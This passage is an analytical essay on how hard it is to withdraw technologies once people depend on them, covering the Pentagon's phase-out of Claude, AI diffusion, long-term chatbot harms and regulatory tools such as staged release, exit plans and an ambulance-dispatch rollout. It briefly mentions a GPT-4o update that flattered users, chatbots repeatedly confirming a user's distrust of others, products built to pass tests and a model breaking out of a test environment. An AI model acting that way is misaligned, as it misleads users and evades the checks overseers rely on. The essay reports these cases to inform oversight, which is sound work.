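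The US Department of Defense had been using Claude in classified work since 2024. Claude was part of Maven, a system that helps analyse intelligence, and the contractor Palantir supplied the platform. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) relays BBC reporting that Claude helped sort satellite and drone images and identify possible military targets.

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the military's classified networks within hours of the ban, as Scientific American reported. So the Pentagon had an alternative almost immediately, but it took months to put one in place:

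| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 17 March | Its chief AI officer said it would take over a month to start replacing them in operations in Iran |
| 2 September | The 180 days ran out |
| 10 September | A senior official said that about 90% of the classified work had moved |
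| Early October | The department stopped using Claude |

The order and its deadline come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. The March estimate comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Removal therefore took about seven months, a month longer than the order allowed. A former defence official told the BBC that such systems aren't plug-and-play and that removing one after integration is painful. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites reports that the military was using Claude in the war with Iran within days of the ban.

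Accounts differ on how smoothly the Pentagon moved away from Anthropic's models. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in September that Maven had switched to other models months earlier. He also said that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. But several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude for intelligence work, including operations against Iran, until early October. Both accounts could be true if some of that work ran outside Maven. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Michael and Sankar both had an interest in describing the change as a success, and neither gave a measure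 of errors or delays.

The handover also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes the company's complaint that the department called it a security risk while requiring it to supply Claude for up to six more months. One would expect both from a customer that wants to leave but can't do so immediately, even though they look inconsistent. If Anthropic had switched the models off in March, some military operations would have had to go without them for at least a month.

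Michael concluded that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. The Pentagon now uses several, which should make it easier to drop any one supplier, as Collingridge would have advised, but doesn't reduce the military's dependence on AI models in general. One official told Vincent that he refuses to see staff whose work has not been through an AI model at least once. He wants them to learn a new skill, but the rule could also weaken their ability to work without AI.

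Dependence can also be shallower. Another official said they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where staff could not build AI agents or connect the models to their email. Withdrawing these limited government tools should be easier than removing a model from Maven.

### The litigation over the ban

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

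On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making military operations fail. This is an argument about dependence, because an unexpected shutdown is dangerous only if the military has no adequate substitute ready. It supports keeping a spare supplier at least as strongly as excluding Anthropic.

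On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (*Lawfare*, 2026) that the court would probably agree. But even if Anthropic won, the Pentagon would not have to start using Claude again.

The Pentagon removed Claude because of a dispute over terms, but removing it would have taken similar work if the model had turned out to be unsafe. The main difference would have been urgency, since seven months is tolerable in a contract dispute but far too long if the model is misidentifying targets.

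### Reliance on foreign models

The Pentagon knew which supplier it wanted to remove, but companies can download Chinese open-weight models and run them on their own machines without telling anyone. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American businesses were adopting these models so widely that removing them later would take years. According to The Record, their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

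The forecast of "years" is plausible for the economy as a whole, though the people who made it favour restrictions. If the Pentagon took seven months to remove one company's models, even with a direct order and a ready replacement, thousands of businesses with no common deadline would probably take longer. Each would have to find where it used the model, adapt its software to another one, and check that the results were still good enough.

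A company that uses a model for something simple, such as drafting replies to customers, might switch to another model in weeks. If the model runs on someone else's servers, the company may lose access before it is ready to switch. Open weights protect users from such a sudden loss, but they also make it harder for a government to make everyone stop using the model.

Britain depends on foreign developers for AI models, and in December 2026 its business secretary argued that mandatory tests could cause the country to lose access to them. A developer might decide that the British market was too small to justify the testing, or might release its models there months late.

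This argument is stronger the more the tests would burden the developer. Companies already let AISI test some of their models voluntarily, so a legal duty to allow similar tests might add little burden. A company would have more reason to leave if a test forced it to change its model or reveal trade secrets. The argument is about the consequences of regulating, as Hendrie's was in 1972, and doesn't show that untested models are safe.

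If the business secretary is right, waiting will make the problem worse. A country would lose more from a foreign developer's departure if its hospitals and banks relied on the developer's model than if people mostly used it to draft emails. Britain could reduce the risk by recognising tests carried out abroad or by keeping a second supplier for important services.

### The argument that AI spreads slowly

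The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried about running out of time. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into products and changing how people do their jobs. Electricity's productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too.

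In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change safety-critical work most slowly, because mistakes there are costly and regulators often demand evidence. They examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also warn against judging AI's influence by how many people have tried it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

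If they are right, society can learn from early use of a technology before it becomes dependent on it. Driverless cars are evidence for their view. Waymo's weekly rides doubled roughly every seven and a half months between May 2023 and November 2026. Even if rides kept growing at that pace, which is doubtful, Waymo's cars would need at least six more years to reach a tenth of American driving.

Hospitals had already widely adopted Epic's sepsis alarm model by the time outside researchers exposed its hidden errors. The model therefore fits less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, though they cite it as an example of how such errors slow adoption in medicine. The Pentagon also took less than two years to go from first using Claude in classified work to relying on it in a war.

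The difference seems to be who has to approve the product. Waymo needed permits from California at each stage, whereas Epic could add an alarm to software that hospitals already had, and the Pentagon could approve its own purchases. Adoption in safety-critical work is therefore slow partly because rules require evidence first, and it would be a mistake to treat that slowness as a reason to do without the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, since they name regulation as one of the limits on speed and want it extended to new high-stakes uses.

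The figure for working hours also measures adoption rather than dependence. An intelligence unit might use a model for only half an hour a day and still be unable to do that work without it. A better test would be to switch the model off for a day and see what staff can no longer do.

### Harms from sustained use

Slow adoption helps only if someone uses the extra time to look for the right harms. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Microsoft's Bing chatbot went wrong in long conversations, which its developers apparently hadn't expected people to have. Testers who judged one reply at a time could miss such a problem no matter how much time they had.

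*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, October 2026) extended this point from long conversations to months of use. Its example is a person who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, and none would fail a safety test on its own. Over many sessions, however, the chatbot may keep confirming the same view and learn which explanations the person accepts, until the person finds it harder to consider others.

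Li and colleagues draw on research into social media, where people choose what to read and are then influenced by it. In one study, users who received approval for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. Averages can hide such effects. Another study found that social media use was associated with better mood in some teenagers, worse mood in others, and little difference in the rest.

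Li and colleagues hypothesize that a chatbot might influence people more than a feed does, because it can write a new answer to each objection and, if it has a memory, use what a person told it weeks before. Repeated use can also help people learn or feel less lonely, so researchers have to say in advance which changes would count as harm.

The existing evidence is short-term and mixed. In a three-week study, repeated conversations with an over-agreeable chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real social lives. In a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot and different kinds of conversation, neither had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but loneliness may have led them to use it more.

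Neither study can establish the effects of a year of use, just as two years of leaded petrol in Ohio could not establish the effects of twenty. Tests with simulated users can show whether a chatbot keeps agreeing over a hundred sessions, but not whether a real person becomes isolated.

A longer trial would be feasible. If 2% of people develop a serious problem in a year and a chatbot's memory feature raises that to 3%, researchers would need about 3,900 people in each group to detect the increase, by the formula from the vaccine trials. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit that many. The trial's length is a bigger obstacle, because a model may be retired before the year is over. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and retired it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, so a one-year study starting at its release would have ended eight months after it was retired.

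Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a feature that stays the same from one model to the next. Li and colleagues suggest varying one policy, such as how the chatbot responds to disagreement or what it remembers, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They also want companies to state how long their studies lasted, whom they covered and which settings they used.

One objection to long studies is that they are expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues respond that the evidence required should depend on the product's role, so a tool for one isolated task would need much less than a chatbot sold as a companion. They don't ask for proof that a product causes no long-term harm, and they would let companies try reversible safeguards while the studies continue. This is reasonable, but it leaves open who decides how much evidence is enough. Researchers would also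 have to collect intimate conversations over long periods, so Li and colleagues ask for consent, limited storage and as little data as possible.

The timing of a study matters as well as its length. If a company gives a new memory feature to everyone on the same day, researchers have no unexposed group for comparison, the same problem Patterson found in Kehoe's work on lead. If the company gives the feature to a random half of its users first, researchers can compare the two halves until the other half gets it.

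## Ways to evaluate before dependence forms

In most of the earlier cases, people discovered a problem only after the product was in use. How much the delay mattered depended on how hard it was to stop using the product.

| Case | Known before wide use | Learned later | Time taken | Cost of reversal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US reactors | No experiment had shown that emergency cooling worked | In small tests, the coolant missed the core | About 7 years from the 1963 order | Very high, even before most plants ran | Power limits, then decades of modifications |
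| Leaded petrol | No clear poisoning after two years' use | Children with more lead did worse at school | About 50 years | High, because engines and refineries relied on it | Phase-out from 1973 to 1996 |
| RotaShield | A few bowel obstructions in trials | One or two extra cases per 10,000 infants | 14 months | Low in the US, high where rotavirus killed many children | Withdrawn |
| Makena | Fewer premature births in one trial | No benefit in a larger trial | 8 years | Low for patients, but the legal process was slow | Withdrawn after more than three further years |
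| Epic's sepsis alarm | The company's own accuracy figures | It missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan | 3 years | Low | Some hospitals switched it off, and Epic replaced it |
| Waymo's taxis | Test drives and simulations | Fewer injuries on city streets, trouble at freeway roadworks | Several years | Low | Banned from California freeways only |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good results on the usual tests | It flattered users | 3 days | Very low | OpenAI restored the earlier version |

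How long it took to find a harm depended largely on the kind of harm. A big enough trial could have found the rare injury caused by RotaShield, which appeared quickly. Lead did its damage too slowly for any study lasting a few months to find it.

The harm from withdrawing a technology depended more on whether a substitute was available. OpenAI still had the old GPT-4o on its servers, and doctors at Michigan were still looking for sepsis themselves. Children in poor countries had no other rotavirus vaccine, so the withdrawal of RotaShield harmed them even though they had never used it.

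### Approval before any use

The strictest option is to keep a product off the market until its maker has shown it is safe enough. This works if the test resembles real use and lasts long enough for the harm to appear. Merck's rotavirus trial met both conditions. The 1925 study of leaded petrol did not resemble real use and was too short to reveal the harm.

A manufacturer can also design a product to perform better in tests than in normal use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleanly during official emissions tests but polluted far more on the road. Regulators can make this harder by keeping some tests secret and by checking products bought from ordinary shops.

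Approval can also come too late. The Atomic Energy Commission reviewed final safety data only after a utility had built its plant. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions (marked-up copy of the law, Osborne Clarke, 2026). A model that breaks out of a developer's test environment may therefore do harm before the Act's market rules apply to it.

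The two-period model suggests that approval before use makes the most sense when the decision to use a technology is very expensive or impossible to reverse, as with building a reactor or publishing an AI model's weights.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the regulator limits how many people may use the product, or where and for what purposes they may use it, and loosens the limits as evidence arrives. The theory of caps on scaling explains why a regulator might do this even when the firm knows more than the regulator. The rule of three gives a rough guide to how big each step should be.

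Suppose a stage with n users ends without a serious injury. The true rate is then probably below 3/n. If the next stage has g times as many users, the expected number of injuries in it is at most:

g × n × 3/n = 3g

Doubling the number of users could therefore lead to about six injuries, and a tenfold increase to about 30. These limits are the same whether the first stage had a hundred users or a million. A regulator who would not accept 30 injuries should not allow tenfold steps.

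The calculation covers only harms that appear before the stage ends. If an injury takes five years to develop, a company that doubles its users every six months will pass through ten stages and have about a thousand times as many users before the first case appears.

Waymo's growth in California supports staged release, and the freeway ban shows that a cap on uses can be more precise than a cap on users. But even when few places in a country use a system, some of them can depend on it completely. If a regulator lets a new system into 1% of hospitals and one of them is the only hospital for miles, withdrawing the system there could be dangerous. Regulators that set a cap should therefore also require each early user to keep an alternative.

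Staged release fails if the product moves to wider use automatically. It should stay at its current stage unless the company produces the evidence required for the next one. If it expands whenever nobody objects, an overworked regulator will end up approving expansions it had no time to review.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed. The company learns what the rules require, and the regulator sees the product before it has many users. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016.

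Under the AI Act, each EU country should have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, also lets the EU's AI Office run a sandbox for systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. Companies can include their plans for real-world testing in the sandbox plan they agree with the regulator. The amendments also extend real-world testing outside sandboxes to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

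In the best-known study of sandbox results, economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that firms entering Britain's financial sandbox went on to raise about 15% more capital than firms that did not. This doesn't show that supervisors caught more harmful products or that customers were safer. Finding that out would require comparing complaints, losses and withdrawals among products that went through a sandbox and similar ones that did not.

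A sandbox needs supervisors who understand the product and have time to watch it. It also needs an end date and published results, even when a trial goes badly. Without these, a company may advertise its place in the sandbox as a mark of approval. A regulator that selects promising firms may also start to want them to succeed, which was part of the problem with the Atomic Energy Commission.

### Rollouts that keep a comparison group

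A randomised rollout gives a product to a randomly chosen part of the population first, so that researchers have an unexposed group for comparison. In a stepped rollout, every hospital or town eventually gets the product, in random order. Until the last step, researchers can compare places that have it with places still waiting.

The Gambia introduced hepatitis B vaccination for infants in steps from 1986, with vaccination teams starting in random order over four years. Researchers wanted to know whether the vaccine would prevent liver cancer, which can take decades to develop. The staggered start gave them similar groups of children to compare as they grew up. A stepped rollout can therefore help evaluate slow effects if someone keeps records of who received what.

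Random assignment is what made MetroHealth's evidence on Epic's sepsis alarm stronger than Prisma Health's, and the Polish colonoscopy study lacked it.

Stepped rollouts don't give a reliable comparison if the product affects people who don't have it yet, as the exhaust from leaded petrol did. Researchers can reduce this problem by introducing the product to whole towns at a time, but they then need more people in the study, because residents of one town share many of the same conditions.

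A supplier can rarely equip every hospital at once, so some would have to wait even without a lottery. This weakens some people's objection that it is unfair to make anyone wait for something useful. Deciding the order by lottery is at least as fair as serving the richest hospitals first, and we learn more from it.

### Expiry dates and withdrawal triggers

An approval can expire unless the company supplies new evidence, as with conditional medicines in Europe, so the company no longer gains from delay.

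An expiry date on an approval is credible only if the regulator is willing to let the approval lapse. If a thousand hospitals have reorganised themselves around a system by the time its approval expires, the regulator will probably renew it regardless of the evidence. The approval should therefore expire before dependence is likely, or the regulator should cap use until the evidence is in.

A withdrawal trigger is a result that the regulator and the company agree in advance is grounds for stopping or restricting the product. The board that oversaw Merck's rotavirus trial had one, so it didn't have to argue about the threshold after infants had been hurt.

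A trigger for withdrawing a program must specify the exact measure it uses. Vadlamani and colleagues recount the dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, the program marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer answered that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for defendants of every race. Both statements can be true of the same data, so a contract that only promised to withdraw the program if it proved "unfair" would not have settled the dispute.

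Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless product, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Each check therefore needs a stricter threshold than a single test at the end would.

Someone must also be ready to act on an alert, since an alert alone did not stop OpenAI's training run promptly in September 2026. Whoever sets a trigger should specify who stops the system and how quickly, and people should rehearse stopping it.

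### Keeping reversal cheap

All these options work better if society can still easily stop using the technology. In the earlier worked example, lowering the reversal cost from 34 to 10 would raise the value of release from −4 to 8. Society could therefore spend up to 8 on a backup system that lowered the cost this much and still do no worse than with a ban.

The simplest backup is the old system, kept in working order. It costs money even while it sits idle, so it is a likely target for budget cuts. A regulator can protect it by making its upkeep a condition of approving the new system.

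People also need practice working without the technology. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. A hospital could similarly ask its doctors to perform some colonoscopies without AI, and it could track how many growths they find. That would maintain their skills and reveal any decline before the software failed.

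Using several suppliers helps if their products are independent. Two chatbots from different companies may run on the same model, so a fault in that model could disable both. Contracts may not make this obvious, so a buyer should ask what each product depends on.

### Exit plans in European finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks to plan how they would leave an important technology supplier. The act also covers insurers and investment firms (EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*) and has applied since 17 January 2025 (EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022)).

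DORA requires a financial firm to be able to end such a contract without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or giving clients a worse service. Exit plans must be documented, "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically (text reproduced in Springlex, 2022). The firm must also identify alternatives and plan how to remove the service and its data from the supplier.

The law also specifies events that must entitle a firm to end a contract. A template from the compliance vendor Orbiq summarises these as:

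- a significant breach by the supplier
- monitoring that reveals circumstances capable of altering its performance
- evidence of weakness in how it manages technology risk
- a situation in which regulators can no longer supervise the firm effectively

These are rights to leave, so they are weaker than triggers that force a withdrawal. But a bank that has such a right doesn't have to negotiate for it during a crisis.

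The text adopted by the Council of the EU also requires contracts for critical services to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves away from it. The Pentagon needed such a period when it stopped using Claude.

Under DORA, supervisors also assess how hard each supplier would be to replace, including whether real alternatives exist and how much time, money and risk a move would involve. They count banks that rely on a supplier indirectly, through a subcontractor, to address the problem of two products built on one hidden system. Spain's securities regulator reports that they published their first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025 (CNMV, 2025). The list has 19 companies, according to *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings* (Sikder, 2026).

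A plan can still be worse than it looks on paper. The European Central Bank's good practices for banks that use cloud computing (ECB, 2025) include using several suppliers or a backup, and not relying solely on a supplier's own certificates for disaster recovery, according to CMS's *ECB issues new guidance on outsourcing cloud services*. The most convincing test is to move a real service to the alternative for a day and see what fails.

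Plans that work individually can fail when everyone uses them at once. Suppose ten banks use supplier A, and each plans to move to supplier B, which can take on only two more customers. Each bank could test its plan successfully, but if A failed, eight would be left without a supplier. Only a supervisor who sees all ten plans can spot this problem.

DORA's rules are also about keeping services running, so they don't cover whether a service is good for customers. A regulator could still apply similar exit rules to hospitals or ambulance services that use AI. These rules would not show whether the AI was safe, but they would make it easier to stop using an unsafe one.

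### Grandfathering

When lawmakers introduce a safety requirement, they often exempt products already in use, which is called grandfathering. This spares people who obeyed the old rules from sudden costs, avoids overwhelming the regulator and reduces opposition to the new law. But the exempt products are the ones society already depends on, and they may be the least tested.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical, but it let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without new testing. The EPA could demand tests on one of these only after finding that it might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people or the environment were exposed to a lot of it. The agency often lacked the data to make that finding because nobody had done the tests. In almost thirty years, it required testing of fewer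 than 200 of these chemicals.

Even strong evidence of harm was not always enough to keep a ban in place. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989 after ten years of work, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk.

Congress reformed the law in 2016. The EPA can now order tests more easily, no longer has to choose the least burdensome rule, and must evaluate existing chemicals, starting with those it considers most urgent. In 2024 it issued a new ban on chrysotile, the main type of asbestos still in use. But the law requires only about twenty high-priority evaluations at a time, and each may take three years or more. At that rate, evaluating a tenth of the original 62,000 chemicals would take more than 900 years. Many of them are no longer made or are probably harmless, so the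 EPA doesn't need to evaluate them all, but it has to choose which ones to evaluate without data on most of them.

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which took effect in 2007, made companies responsible for providing safety data instead. Anyone who made or imported at least a tonne of a substance a year had to register it with safety data, even if it had been on sale for decades. Companies could keep selling while they gathered the data. The deadline was 2010 for the largest volumes and some of the most dangerous substances, 2013 for medium volumes and 2018 for the rest. Regulators later found gaps in many of the files, because companies had written them and officials could check only some. Even so, Europe got data on more than 20,000 substances in about the time the EPA had spent on its asbestos ban.

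The AI Act is closer to the American law of 1976. The 2026 amendments postponed its special duties for "high-risk" systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as dispatching ambulances, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

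A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same model, so a company that lawfully sold one before the duties began can keep selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private buyers have no such deadline. The Act's bans, such as the one on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, also apply to existing systems.

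| Law | Products already in use | Who must act first | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemicals law, 1976 | Stay on sale without new tests | The regulator | None |
| US chemicals law after 2016 | Stay on sale while the regulator works through them | The regulator, with stronger powers | None for the whole list |
| REACH | Stay on sale if companies register them with data | The company | 2018 |
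| AI Act, private users | Exempt until the design changes significantly | The company, if it changes the design | None |
| AI Act, public authorities | Exempt for a limited period | The supplier and the authority | 2 August 2030 |

The exemption gives a company a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid major changes afterwards, even ones that would make the system safer. The problem may be limited because AI products are updated often, but it isn't obvious when an update counts as significant. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that many applications run on another company's model, which may change outside the application owner's control. A court might have to decide whether such a change ends the exemption.

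Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act overregulates, but people who want stricter rules have a different reason to worry about the delay, since every system launched during the extra twelve or sixteen months joins the exempt group. A better compromise, modelled on REACH, would let old systems stay in use but give each one a date by which its owner must supply evidence. The systems that would be hardest to withdraw should have the earliest dates.

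### Planning the data before release

Once a whole city uses a new system, researchers can no longer measure how the old one performed. They need to collect that baseline before the switch, using the same measurements they will later use for the new system.

Companies often try to use data collected for another purpose. For years, California required driverless car developers to report each time a safety driver took over during testing. Many people read these reports as a ranking of developers, though the state did not intend them as comparisons. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that this was a mistake because a developer that tests on difficult streets will have more takeovers than one that tests on quiet streets, even if its cars are better.

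Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write down beforehand what they want to claim and what data would support it. They should define the harmful event, count the opportunities for it to occur, specify the conditions and choose a fair comparison. For a hospital alarm, evaluators would record every patient the alarm monitored, including those it didn't flag, and when a doctor first suspected the illness. Researchers studying Epic's alarm had to infer that time from orders for tests and drugs.

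The logs also have to help engineers find the cause of a failure, so they should include the software version, what the software recommended and what the user did. Good records save engineers some time, which matters because, as Vadlamani and colleagues note, engineers fixing a live system have little time and usually can't retrain the whole model.

The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The 2026 amendments removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard template for these monitoring plans and instead require it to publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Companies will find a voluntary template more convenient, but if each counts failures differently, regulators will struggle to compare their products.

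### A worked example with ambulances

A hypothetical city's ambulance service answers 600 emergency calls a day in ten districts of equal size. About 30 are life-threatening, and ambulances reach 75% of those on time. The service wants to buy an AI system that decides which ambulance to send. It could introduce the system in five stages.

| Stage | Length | Calls the system affects | Evidence needed to continue |
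|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past calls | Before purchase | None | It does at least as well as dispatchers in simulation, including during a storm or a major accident |
| Silent running | 8 weeks | None | No serious error in 33,600 calls |
| Advice to dispatchers in one district | 8 weeks | 3,360 | No serious error, and dispatchers overrule it when they should |
| Random half of the districts each week | 52 weeks | About 109,000 | On-time arrivals fall by no more than 3 percentage points |
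| Nine districts at a time | 2 years, then approval expires | About 197,000 a year | No clear rise in deaths |

During silent running, the system makes recommendations that nobody sees. A serious error means recommending no ambulance, or one that can't respond. If the system makes no serious errors in 33,600 calls, the rate is probably below one in 11,200. But dispatchers are still moving the ambulances, so only real use can show whether the system would leave part of the city without cover an hour later.

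In the fourth stage, a lottery each week picks five districts to use the system while the other five dispatch by hand. To detect a fall in on-time arrivals from 75% to 72%, the number of life-threatening calls needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.03²

This gives about 3,400. Calls in the same district and week share the same weather and traffic, so each adds less information than an independent call would. If that raises the requirement by 40%, the trial needs about 9,500 life-threatening calls in all, which takes 45 weeks. Running the trial for a full year would also cover every season.

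The service has to decide whether 3 points is strict enough. A fall of that size would mean about 330 more late ambulances a year, but halving the limit would make the trial about four times as long. Lee and colleagues note that developers often call an AI system "no worse than baseline", which is a weak argument if the baseline is bad. If the city's ambulances were already dangerously slow, the service should require an improvement.

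Arriving on time is also a surrogate for survival, the outcome that matters. If 10% of patients in life-threatening emergencies die, detecting a rise to 11% would take almost 30,000 such calls split equally between the two methods, or nearly three years in this city. With nine out of ten districts using the system, it would take the city more than seven years, but five similar cities that pooled their results could do it in about 18 months, before the approval expires. These figures ignore the similarity between calls in the same district, so the trial might need to run longer or include more cities.

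The service needs two stopping rules. First, if a serious error reaches a patient, every district returns to manual dispatch until independent investigators have explained the error. This rule is necessary because the third stage covers only 3,360 calls. Even if none of them involves a serious error, the true rate could be one in 1,120, which would mean about 98 serious errors over the following year if nobody stopped the system.

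Second, an independent board compares on-time arrivals every three months. It stops the trial if the districts using the system are behind by more than 5 points after three months, 3.5 after six or 2.8 after nine. The limits tighten because the estimate becomes more precise. With these limits, the board would have less than a 2% chance of stopping a system that was as good as the dispatchers. But a system 5 points worse would cause about 70 late arrivals before the first check.

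To preserve a fallback, dispatchers keep working by hand half the time during the trial and one week in ten afterwards. The board should compare these manual weeks with the year before the trial, because if dispatchers lost their skill, manual dispatch would get worse and the system would look better by comparison than it was.

The London Ambulance Service took a riskier course in October 1992 by switching the whole city to a new computerised dispatch system at once. The system lost track of ambulances, and some callers waited for hours. Staff went back to a partly manual method the next day. When the computer failed completely on 4 November, the backup computer didn't take over, and staff had to use paper.

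The imaginary city should therefore switch the system off without warning a few times a year, first on quiet nights and later at busy times. Dispatchers need the position of every ambulance from a source that doesn't depend on the AI supplier. The contract should require the supplier to keep providing the system for six months after notice and to hand over the data in a usable form. It should also forbid changes to the underlying model until the new version has gone through silent running. If dispatchers can't take over within a few minutes during a drill, the service should go back to using the system in only half the districts until they can.
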